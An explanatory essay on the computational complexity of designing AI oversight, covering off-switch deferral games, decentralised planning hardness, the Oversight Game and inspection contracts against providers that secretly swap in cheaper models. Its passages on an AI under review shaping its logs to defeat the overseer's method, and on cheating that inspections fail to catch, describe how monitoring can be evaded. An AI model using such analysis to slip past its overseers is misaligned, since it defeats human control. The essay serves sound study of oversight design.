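# Does the computational intractability of optimal oversight design matter in practice?

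## What would it mean for the best oversight to be too hard to compute?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework that treats monitoring and intervention as the core activities of oversight. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) places people at every stage, from the system's design through its operation to the later review of its failures. Much of this work follows rules set in advance, such as which records to read, when the system must ask for approval and what triggers a shutdown. An oversight design is such a rule for monitoring, questioning, checking or stopping an AI system, and the overseer is the person or institution that applies it.

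Finding the best oversight design may take more computation than is feasible. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives reasons to think so. Researchers have proved hardness results for planning when an AI should defer to a person and for verifying that an AI system is safe. How much such a result should worry an overseer depends on exactly what it proves, which is usually less than the word "intractable" suggests.

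### Oversight as an optimisation problem

Before a computer can look for the best oversight design, somebody has to specify the allowed designs, what is known about the AI and the world (usually as probabilities), and the value to maximise. An instance is one case with all its numbers filled in. If an overseer cannot specify the designs, the knowledge or the value, for example because nobody can put a figure on the harm of a missed incident, the problem is not yet computational and complexity theory does not apply.

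In a small example, an AI agent works overnight and leaves n activity logs, and a reviewer has time to read only some of them. The allowed designs are the possible selections of logs. The known information is what each log is likely to reveal, and the value is whatever the reviewer hopes to get from the reading. The reviewer either reads a given log or skips it, so n logs allow 2ⁿ selections. Sixty logs allow 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that scored a billion selections a second would need about 37 years to try them all, and about 73 years if there were one more log.

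A large number of possible selections doesn't prove that finding the best one is hard. Sixty names can be put in about 8 × 10⁸¹ orders, far more than the 10¹⁸ possible selections from sixty logs, yet a laptop can sort the names almost instantly. A good sorting method needs only a few hundred comparisons and skips nearly all of the possible orders. Choosing logs can be just as easy. Suppose each log has its own score, the scores simply add up, and the reviewer can read ten logs. The reviewer can then sort the logs by score and read the top ten, without comparing all the possible selections.

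Choosing which logs to read is harder when they overlap. Suppose a reviewer wants to see all six of a night's suspicious incidents by reading as few logs as possible. Log A covers incidents 1, 2, 3 and 4, log B covers 1, 3 and 5, and log C covers 2, 4 and 6. A reviewer who starts with the fullest log, A, still needs B and C, and so reads three logs when B and C alone would have been enough. Log A's value depends on which other logs the reviewer reads, so ranking logs individually won't reliably find the smallest set. The answer is easy to see with three logs but not with thousands. This is the set covering problem, one of the standard hard problems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

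### Polynomial time, reductions and the harder classes

Complexity theorists rate an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, using the slowest input of each size (the worst case). An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Going from 60 logs to 120 multiplies n² by four and 2ⁿ by about 10¹⁸. Theorists usually call polynomial-time algorithms efficient and those whose steps grow faster inefficient, a convention Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed in 1965.

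P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, so "NP" does not mean "not polynomial". *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a jigsaw, which may take a long search to solve but can be checked at a glance. Likewise, in the log problem, finding five logs that cover every incident may be laborious, but a colleague can check five proposed logs in minutes.

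A reduction is a quick translation of one problem into another, and it shows that the second problem is at least as hard as the first. For example, vertex cover is the problem of placing guards at k junctions of a road network so that every road has a guard at one end or the other, and it is known to be hard. It can be translated into the problem of choosing k logs that cover every incident. Each road becomes an incident, and each junction becomes a log that covers the incidents on the roads meeting there. Then k guards can watch every road exactly when k logs can cover every incident, so a fast method for choosing logs would also be a fast method for placing guards. Translating the log problem into a hard problem would not show that choosing logs is hard, because easy problems can be translated into hard ones too.

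A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found the first natural example of an NP-complete problem, satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. They showed how to write the entire run of any checking procedure as one formula that has a satisfying assignment exactly when the procedure accepts. Richard Karp then linked satisfiability to other problems, including vertex cover and set covering, through chains of reductions, and thousands of NP-complete problems are now known. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists, meaning that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

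| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Is this list of logs in order of date? |
| NP | A "yes" has short evidence that is quick to check | Does this number have a divisor between 2 and d? |
| NP-complete | In NP, and at least as hard as everything else in NP | Do some k logs cover every incident? |
| NP-hard | At least as hard as everything in NP, and perhaps outside it | Find the smallest set of logs that covers every incident |
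| coNP | A "no" has a short counterexample that is quick to check | Is this formula true whatever values its variables take? |
| PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can Black force a win in Go on an n × n board if play stops after n² rounds? |
| NEXP | Like NP, but the evidence and the check may be exponentially long | Can two agents who see different things reach a target score by following plans made in advance? |

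The last two rows matter for oversight because an overseer and an AI rarely see the same things. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes how planning gets harder as information gets worse. A single planner who sees the whole situation can find the best plan in polynomial time. If the planner sees only part of it and the number of steps is limited, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. With two or more agents, each seeing something different, it becomes NEXP-hard. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. An agent with two actions and two possible observations at each step has about a million possible histories after ten steps. A full plan for those ten steps must include an action for every history that can occur before the last move, and the number of such plans has about 105,000 digits.

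### Four different claims

"Optimal oversight is intractable" can mean at least four things, and an argument that proves one of them often gets quoted for another.

Intractability may mean that the best design is hard to find, which is what most of the proofs show. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a model in which an AI decides whether to act, wait for a person's approval or shut itself off. The problem is to find the best policy pair, which consists of one rule for the human and one for the AI, each mapping what that party observes to an action. Deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. Once a pair is written down, computing its payoff is quick, and following it only requires looking up actions in a table.

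The stronger claim that even a good design is hard to find needs its own proof, because NP-complete problems differ in how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution. For the problem of placing guards at road junctions, a simple polynomial-time algorithm never uses more than twice the minimum number. Finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another is also NP-complete, but no comparable approximation is possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*.

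Some designs are easy to state but hard to carry out. Suppose an overseer adopts the rule "inspect first the component with the largest Shapley value". The Shapley value is a component's average contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added. As Garrido-Merchán notes, computing it is #P-complete for weighted voting, where members hold different numbers of votes. This means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem, which is at least as hard as telling whether a solution exists. For some other ways of describing a group, the value can be computed in polynomial time. In machine learning, people usually estimate it from a random sample of orders.

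The most drastic claim is that a problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, however long it runs. The classic example is Turing's halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Planning with partial information and no time limit is another. Adding computers does not help with an undecidable problem, though it helps up to a point with one that is merely intractable. A thousand machines, for example, would get through the 2⁶⁰ selections of logs in about two weeks. A small change to a problem can also remove its undecidability. With a deadline, planning with partial information is in PSPACE, so it is still hard, but some algorithm solves it.

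### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

Hardness is a property of a whole problem, meaning an infinite family of instances, so a single instance such as last night's sixty logs cannot be NP-hard. Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance, but one may still solve nearly all of those that arise in practice. The standard example is satisfiability, which is NP-complete, but some algorithms solve it in polynomial time on average, or on large classes of instances of practical interest.

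That is not a good reason to dismiss the worst case. According to the Stanford notes, worst-case complexity is often the more reliable guide to difficulty, unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about which inputs are likely. An overseer can rely on the typical case, meaning the instances that arise in use, only if they can describe it, which may be hard for AI systems that are a few months old.

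The theorems also describe how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the input size, n. An algorithm that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps counts as efficient even though it would never finish in practice, and one whose steps grow as 2 to the power 0.000001n counts as inefficient even though that formula gives only 2 when n is a million. Such extreme cases are rare among natural problems, but a theorem about growth still doesn't determine how hard a problem is at n = 60. And most of the theorems concern exact answers, which an overseer may not need.

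### Four tests for a hardness result

Whether a given proof predicts real difficulty comes down to four questions about the oversight problem behind it.

Whether the overseer needs the exact optimum depends on what a near-optimal choice gets wrong. A reviewer who reads six logs when five would have covered every incident loses perhaps half an hour. But if the selected logs cover only five of six incidents, and the sixth is the one that matters, the selection is nearly useless, even if its coverage is close to optimal in percentage terms.

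The hard instances may not occur in practice, since reductions tend to produce odd ones. The translation from road networks yields incidents that each appear in exactly two logs, in a pattern that can be as complicated as any road network. Real logs might each cover one unbroken stretch of the night, which would make the problem easy. A simple procedure takes the earliest incident not yet covered, chooses the log that includes it and runs latest, and repeats until every incident is covered. This always gives the smallest selection.

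It also matters who chooses the instance. Past nights are some guide to the next one if the logs come from ordinary operation. But if the AI under review writes the logs and has something to hide, it partly chooses the pattern of overlaps, so a method that did well on past nights is not guaranteed to do well on the next. The hardness proof does not show whether an AI could actually construct instances that defeat its overseer's method.

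Finally, it matters which unproved assumption the result uses. An NP-hardness proof rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ. Many sharper results, which say roughly how long a problem must take, relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999. It held that solving 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three terms in every clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. The Stanford notes still describe the hypothesis as widely believed, but an OpenAI model refuted it with a new algorithm in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gave the algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, using an algorithm discovered by a Claude model that also counts the satisfying assignments.

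Any claim that an oversight problem needs exponential time "assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis" lost its support that month, but no overseer's work got easier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. The NP-hardness proofs are unaffected, since whether P equals NP remains open. NEXP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms without any such assumption, because theorists have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P.

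## How hard is it to plan when an AI should defer to a person?

An AI agent that asks permission for every step wastes its overseer's time, and one that never asks will sometimes do harm that a person would have stopped. The best rule for asking lies in between and depends on what the agent and the overseer each know. The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, the model in which Garber and colleagues proved their NP-completeness result, simplifies the problem to a single decision.

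A perfectly rational human and an AI assistant play a one-round game in which they receive the same payoff. The state of the world is random, with probabilities that both players know, and each player gets an observation that may reveal only part of it. The AI has a proposed action, such as running a piece of code. It can act at once, wait for the human's approval or shut itself off. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the AI off. The payoff depends only on the state and on whether the action went ahead, so asking for approval does not itself reduce the payoff. Because the players share a payoff, any difficulty comes from differences in what they know.

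In the original off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the human knew everything the AI knew, and the AI never lost anything by deferring to the human. When the AI knows something the human doesn't, always deferring can be a mistake.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues show this with a small example. A human wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Another program has written code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI can see which. Running the code has the following payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

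| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The human sees the row and the AI sees the column. The −5 reflects that modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code on the newer system only fails to delete anything.

If the AI always waits, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and approves on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The code therefore runs only in the two version 2.0 states. Each state has probability 1/4, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

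The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she can safely approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. The code runs in three of the four states, for an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. A single person who knew both facts would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Confirming that 7/4 is the best the two can do requires comparing all the policy pairs. The AI has three possible actions for each of two observations, which makes nine policies. The human has two actions for each of two observations, which makes four, so there are 36 pairs. Policies that involve chance can be left out because they never beat the best fixed ones. The next table lists the AI's nine policies, each with its payoff when the human gives her best reply.

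| | Shut down on modern | Wait on modern | Act on modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shut down on legacy** | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |
| **Wait on legacy** | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Act on legacy** | 1/2 | 7/4 | 1/2 |

An overseer may dislike the best pair because a quarter of the time, the AI runs useless legacy code on version 2.0 without asking anybody. Garber and colleagues point out that the model's payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case the optimum isn't necessarily desirable. An overseer who objects to unapproved actions can require the AI to wait every time and accept a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4. That also makes planning easy, because the human only has to average each row.

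### How the search grows

If the AI has m possible observations and the human has n, there are 3ᵐ × 2ⁿ policy pairs, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ when each has twenty.

A planner doesn't have to check them all, though, because once one player's rule is fixed, the other's best reply is easy to find, one observation at a time. The planner can go through the human's 2²⁰ rules, about a million, and compute the AI's best reply to each. Exact planning is therefore feasible if the human only ever sees ten or twenty distinguishable cases, even when the AI sees far more. It becomes hard when both players have many possible observations. With sixty each, the human alone has 2⁶⁰ rules, the same as the number of selections in the sixty-log example.

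If the players start from arbitrary strategies and take turns improving them, they can get stuck short of the best payoff. Suppose the human in the File Deletion Game approves only on version 1.0. A best reply for the AI is to wait on legacy code and shut down on modern code. The human's best reply to that is to keep approving only on version 1.0. The payoff is then 3/4, and neither player can raise it by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán proves that in games with a shared payoff the best pair is always a Nash equilibrium, but that an equilibrium can fall short of the best by any amount.

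### From cutting a network to pressing an off switch

An algorithm might avoid both the exhaustive search and the dead ends on some instances, but because the problem is NP-complete, no algorithm can solve every instance quickly unless P equals NP. A proposed pair is quick to check, so proving NP-completeness only requires a reduction from a problem already known to be NP-hard.

Garber and colleagues use maximum cut, the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Deciding whether some split puts at least k links between the groups is NP-complete.

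Any network with n points can be turned into an off-switch game. A state is an ordered pair of points, and all n² pairs are equally likely. The human sees the first point and the AI sees the second. If the action goes ahead, the payoff is n² when the two points are linked, −n⁴ when they are the same point, and 0 otherwise. If the AI is shut off, the payoff is always 0.

Each state has probability 1/n², so when the action goes ahead, a linked pair adds n²/n² = 1 to the expected payoff and an identical pair subtracts n⁴/n² = n². There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different points, so even if all of them were linked and the players acted on every one, the gains would total n(n − 1), which is less than n². (The bound printed in the paper counts each pair of points once instead of in both orders, which halves the possible gains, but the argument still holds after the correction.) Acting on a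 single identical pair therefore loses more than the players could gain from all the other pairs, and they would do better by always shutting off.

So in the best policy pair the AI never acts without asking, because if it acted on seeing some point v, it would act even when the human also saw v. There is also no point on which the AI waits and the human approves, because the action would then go ahead when both saw that point. The group of points on which the human approves and the group on which the AI waits therefore don't overlap. The action goes ahead exactly when the human sees a point in her group and the AI sees a point in its own. Each link between the groups adds 1, and nothing else changes the total.

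The expected payoff is thus the number of links between the two groups. Points that belong to neither group can join either one without reducing that number. Conversely, any split of the network into two groups gives a policy pair whose payoff is the number of links between them. The best policy pair therefore corresponds to a maximum cut, so a fast method for finding the best pair would also find a maximum cut.

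The smallest interesting case is a triangle, three points that are all linked. Of the nine states, six are linked pairs worth 9 each and three are identical pairs worth -81 each. In expectation, each linked pair adds 1 and each identical pair subtracts 9, which is more than all six linked pairs could add together. If the human approves only on point 1 and the AI waits only on points 2 and 3, the action goes ahead in the states (1, 2) and (1, 3), and the expected payoff is (9 + 9)/9 = 2. The maximum cut is also 2, because any split of the triangle leaves at least two points on the same side and the link between them uncut.

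Simple rules do badly on these instances. Garber and colleagues offer a polynomial-time shortcut in which the human ignores the AI's policy and approves whenever the action looks good on average given what she sees. The AI then chooses its best response. They consider this realistic, citing experiments in which players who can't coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two about each other. In the File Deletion Game the shortcut finds the optimum, 7/4. In another of the paper's games it yields 1/3, while the best pair of policies yields 1/2. In the triangle the human faces an average of (−81 + 9 + 9)/3 = −21 whatever point she sees, so she always refuses, and the players earn 0 out of a possible 2. The same happens on every network, because the penalty for an identical pair always makes the average negative.

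Those instances are artificial: the catastrophe occurs exactly when two parties see the same thing and cannot communicate. The proof also concerns only the exact optimum, but efficient algorithms can find cuts reasonably close to the maximum.

### When one player knows what the other knows

If the human and the AI both see the whole state, the best policy is trivial to compute, because they only have to compare the payoffs from acting and not acting and choose the larger. The best policy is also trivial to compute if one player knows everything the other knows, even when neither knows the full state. Garber and colleagues prove that the better-informed player can then make every decision. The AI can therefore always defer to the human if the human is better informed, and never needs to defer if the AI is.

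A message can have the same effect. If the AI in the triangle game could name the point it saw, the human would approve all six linked pairs and no identical ones, and the payoff would rise from 2 to 6. In the File Deletion Game, a single word, "legacy" or "modern", raises the payoff from 7/4 to 2. So these instances are hard because the AI and the human can't communicate, and an overseer who can get a full and honest report has no coordination problem.

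Shorter reports don't remove the difficulty in general, because a game with no communication is the special case with only one possible message. They can also change the best rule unexpectedly. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI has three possible observations. If the AI can send only one message, which conveys nothing, it should always wait. With two possible messages it should almost never wait, and with three it can always wait again.

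Giving the human better information can have a similar effect. In a variant of the File Deletion Game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI should always wait if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the AI should run one kind of code without asking, and the best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. An overseer who improves a dashboard or adds a field to a report may therefore have to rework the rule for when the AI should ask.

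Planning can also be hard when the human has private information. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a hardness result for a game in which only the human has private information and the AI must infer it from her actions.

"Trivial to compute" also assumes that somebody can write out the table. The easy methods take time polynomial in the number of possible observations, which can be enormous. A checklist of forty yes-or-no items has about 10¹² possible results, so even averaging each row would be a large job unless the payoffs followed some pattern.

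### More than one round

In practice, deferral is rarely a single decision. An agent may work for hours, and what it asks early on affects what both it and the person know later. The standard model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The combined actions affect the probabilities of the next state and determine a reward that all the agents share. A policy maps everything an agent has observed so far to its next action. The planner computes all the policies in advance, but each agent must then follow its own without seeing what the others observe.

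Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for two such agents is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. Their reduction starts from a tiling problem. The problem is to decide whether an n × n floor can be covered with a particular tile in the top left corner, given some types of square tile and rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other. Because n is written in binary, a short description can specify a very large floor.

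In the corresponding planning problem, two squares of the floor are picked at random, one binary digit at a time. Each agent learns the position of only one of the squares, then names a tile for it. If both agents have the same square, they must name the same tile. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must be compatible, and the corner must have its required tile. The agents receive 0 if their answers pass these checks and −1 if they fail. Because neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of passing only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole floor. A joint policy with an expected reward of 0 therefore exists exactly when a valid tiling does.

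The game itself stays small because its state records only whether the two positions are equal, adjacent or in the corner, which can be tracked as the digits arrive. A floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares takes 40 steps to specify, but a policy for it must assign a tile to each of about a million squares. Doubling the number of steps to 80 gives about 10¹² squares.

NEXP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact algorithm to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Exact methods for a single agent with partial information and a deadline need only exponential time.

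The result carries over to assistance games, in which a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human fully knows. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) let both players have partial views of the world. They note that these games are equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding the best policy pair is NEXP-hard in general.

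That doesn't quite settle how hard it is to plan when an off switch is used over many rounds. Assistance games allow any set of actions, while the AI in an off-switch game can only act, wait or shut down. A special case like this can be much easier than the general problem. The one-round game, for example, is NP-complete, while the general problem is NEXP-complete. Garber and colleagues left the many-round version to future work.

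Other special cases are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of decentralised problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, including some goal-directed tasks that they could solve optimally in polynomial time. Garrido-Merchán lists another, NP-complete case in which each agent fully observes its own part of the world, neither agent's actions or observations affect the other's part, and only the shared reward connects them. Two rovers exploring different craters might fit this case, but an overseer with a stop button does not, because pressing it changes what the AI can do next.

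Goldman and Zilberstein also found that letting the agents communicate did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. One free message removed the difficulty in the triangle, but messages in their model can have a cost. If the cost is high enough, the agents should never send one, and the planner faces the same problem as it would without communication.

### The Oversight Game

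*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) avoids the information problem by letting both players, an AI and a human, see the full state at every step. A fixed, pretrained agent proposes an action. The AI player then chooses to "play" or "ask" while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The proposed action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case a procedure the human controls may substitute another action or shut the system down. In the main version, both players receive the same reward, with a large penalty for each unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing.

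Overman and Bayati's theorem on minimal oversight concerns joint policies that never lead to an unsafe action. They prove that, if any such policies exist, neither player can improve on one with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing by changing policy alone while keeping the system safe. The policy is safe and has the least oversight by definition. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding it.

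A second theorem shows when a penalty can replace the strict safety requirement. If every unsafe policy has a probability of at least η of causing a violation, then any penalty greater than (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)η) makes every optimal policy safe. Here c_ask and c_over are the costs of asking and overseeing, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. In the paper's gridworld experiment, both costs are 0.1 and γ is 0.99, so the threshold is 20/η. The experiment's penalty of 50 exceeds that threshold only if η is above 0.4. This theorem doesn't supply an algorithm either.

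Despite the missing algorithm, this planning problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. Because both players see the state and share the reward, a planner can treat them as one agent that chooses among four joint actions in each state. It can delete every joint action that might execute something unsafe, then every one that might lead to a state with no actions left, and repeat until nothing changes. Standard methods then find the policy with the highest expected reward among the remaining actions. But the planner needs a full list of the states, the transition probabilities and the unsafe actions.

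Overman and Bayati train the players instead, with each one adjusting its own policy to increase the shared reward. The theory behind this method guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, which is a weak assurance here. One such equilibrium is for the AI never to ask and the human never to oversee, however dangerous the AI is and however large the penalty. Neither gains by changing alone, because asking a human who isn't looking lowers the reward without affecting what happens next.

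Training did find safe policies in the experiments. In the gridworld, the researchers put lava across a route the agent had already learned. The human could only replace a dangerous step with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

A second experiment used 144 tasks for AI assistants with tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock or placing a first trade on an exchange. Two language models with about 30 billion parameters each played the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked at an average of 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. But each task had only seven to ten states, and the researchers had designed it so that the best joint policy was to ask and oversee only at the risky steps. The experiment therefore tests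 whether two models can learn to coordinate on a known answer. It does not show how well they would do if the AI could see a risk that the human could not.

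## How hard is it to decide what to inspect?

An overseer can inspect an AI system's work without waiting for the system to ask, but close inspection takes money or time, so the overseer has to choose what to inspect. In the sixty-log example, the logs already existed, so choosing which ones to read couldn't change them. But if whoever does the work knows the inspection rule in advance, the rule also affects how they do it, and much of the value of inspection comes from deterring cheating.

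Companies that buy answers from AI models see only the output, so a provider can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) presents a way to catch resellers who do this. An auditor collects questions that the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper one tends to answer differently, puts them to both the official service and the reseller, and compares the answers. In tests on 16 services, the method caught all 155 substitutions that made economic sense for a reseller, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model had not been switched. But it needs a genuine service to compare with, so it can't catch an official provider that makes the switch itself.

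*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a different remedy: paying the provider by result so that cheating isn't worthwhile.

### Paying by result

In their model, a provider chooses among n actions, each of which is to run a particular AI model at some cost. The user sees a free but crude signal of the work's quality, such as the length of an answer. The user can then pay for an inspection, such as a human's verdict on the answer, which reveals a more informative outcome. The price of the inspection may depend on the signal.

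Before the work starts, the user commits to an adaptive contract. It lists the signals the user will inspect, a payment for each signal left uninspected, and a payment for each outcome of each inspection. No payment can be negative. The provider runs the model that gives it the highest expected payment minus cost, breaking ties in the user's favor. The user's gain is the expected value of the work minus the expected payments and inspection costs.

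Contracts without inspections are easy to optimise. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains how to do this with linear programming, a standard polynomial-time method for minimising a sum subject to linear constraints. For each action, the user computes the lowest payments that make it the provider's best choice, then picks the action that leaves the largest gain. The same method works for an adaptive contract once the user has decided which signals to inspect. But sixty possible signals allow 2⁶⁰ inspection rules, as many as there were selections of logs.

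Inspection can also cost as much as the entire surplus. In an example from Saig and colleagues, a provider can run a free model whose work is worthless or a model that costs 1 and produces work worth 2. The user sees the same free signal in both cases and can find out which model ran only through an inspection that costs 1. If the user never inspects, the provider earns the same either way, so it runs the free model and the user gains 0. If the user inspects and pays 1 for the good model, the user gains 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The inspection uses up the surplus of 1 that honest cooperation would have produced. In ordinary contracts without inspection, by contrast, the user can always secure some fraction of the surplus by paying the provider a fixed share of the work's value.

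### A network of ways to cheat

To prove that the general problem is hard, Saig and colleagues turn any network with N points into a contract problem. The provider can work honestly at a tiny cost or cheat for free, with one way to cheat for each link in the network. The free signal is a random point, whatever the provider does. Inspecting a point exposes a provider who cheated on any of the links that meet there, but reveals nothing about other cheats. Inspecting one extra signal would expose every cheat, but would cost more than the work is worth.

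The user can deter a particular cheat only by inspecting at least one end of its link, so the inspected points must touch every link, just as the guards had to watch every road in the vertex cover problem. Each of the N + 1 signals is equally likely and inspecting a point costs N + 1, so every point on the user's list adds exactly 1 to the expected cost. The payments are negligible, because honest work costs the provider so little that a small reward for passing an inspection is enough. Honest work is worth just over N and cheating produces nothing. The user's gain is therefore almost exactly the number of points left uninspected, which is N minus the number inspected.

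For example, if the network is a hub linked to three outer points, inspecting either the hub alone or all three outer points deters all cheating, but inspecting the hub leaves a gain of about 3, compared with about 1 for the outer points.

No two uninspected points can be linked, since the cheat on that link would go unnoticed. The best contract therefore finds the largest set of points with no links among them, which is called a maximum independent set. This is the problem of finding the largest fully linked group, with links and gaps swapped, and it is just as hard to approximate. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the user half of the best possible gain, or 1% of it, or any other fixed fraction. (The result would be milder if success meant keeping inspection costs low, because vertex cover has a good approximation.)

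These instances are unusual because the first inspection is useless, the number of ways to cheat grows with the size of the network, and each cheat is visible in exactly two places. A provider choosing among three models faces nothing like this, though a coding agent that could hide a flaw in any of thousands of places comes closer.

### When few inspection rules are worth trying

If the provider has few actions, the user can ignore most inspection rules. A contract that targets one of n actions has to satisfy n − 1 constraints, each of which makes the target at least as attractive as one alternative. Some optimal contract therefore has at most n − 1 nonzero payments, by a standard result about linear programs. Inspecting a signal is pointless if no outcome leads to a payment, so the user never needs to inspect more than n − 1 signals. With three models and sixty signals, that leaves 1,831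 inspection rules instead of 2⁶⁰, and a linear program can find the best payments for each.

The saving disappears as the number of actions grows. Saig and colleagues note that OpenAI offers about 40 text models through its API and that OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, offers about 400. With 40 actions, the limit is 39 inspected signals out of 60, which excludes less than 1% of the possible rules. The problem is also easy for any number of actions if there are few signals, because ten signals allow only 1,024 rules.

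Independent evaluations make the problem easy for a different reason. Suppose the inspection is a fresh test whose result, for any given model, doesn't depend on the first signal, and that better scores are stronger evidence of a more expensive model. A user who wants the most expensive model should then pay only on the strongest evidence that the provider ran it, because a provider running a cheaper model would collect more of any payment made on weaker evidence. The strongest evidence is the highest signal among those left uninspected, and the top score following the highest signal among those inspected. Only these two results need a payment, so the user never has to inspect more than one signal. With sixty signals, that leaves 61 rules to compare, one for inspecting each signal and one for inspecting none.

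The network instances lack this structure because what an inspection reveals depends entirely on which point comes up, and no single result is the best evidence against every cheat. Independence also isn't enough without the assumption about scores. Saig and colleagues prove that if better scores don't reliably indicate more expensive models, finding the best contract is NP-hard even when the inspection just repeats the first test and always costs the same.

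### Chatbot answers and bug fixes

Saig and colleagues computed optimal contracts from two sets of benchmark data. The first was AlpacaEval, which compares models' responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could run any of three OpenAI models. The free signal was whether a response was longer than 250 characters. Each inspection cost $0.30 and consisted of a human comparing the response with the reference response. The researchers assumed that a response was worth $2 to the user if it beat the reference and nothing otherwise.

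| Model | Cost per response | Short responses | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.0003 | 21% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o Mini | $0.0003 | 10% | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0047 | 11% | $1.08 |

Payment by length alone can't get the provider to run GPT-4o, because a bonus for short responses favours GPT-3.5 Turbo and a bonus for long ones favours GPT-4o Mini. Inspecting every response would cost $0.30, more than the $0.20 that GPT-4o adds over GPT-4o Mini. Under the best adaptive contract, the user pays $0.03 for each long response without inspecting it, and inspects each short response, paying $0.47 if it beats the reference. This makes GPT-4o the provider's best choice and gives the user $1.00 per response, 14% more than the closest non-adaptive contract.

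With only two signals there are four inspection rules, so the researchers tried them all. The analysis took about ten minutes on a laptop, most of it spent checking how the results varied with the choice of prompts. When they resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract did strictly better in about 90% of the samples, and the average gain in those was between 1.5% and 21%.

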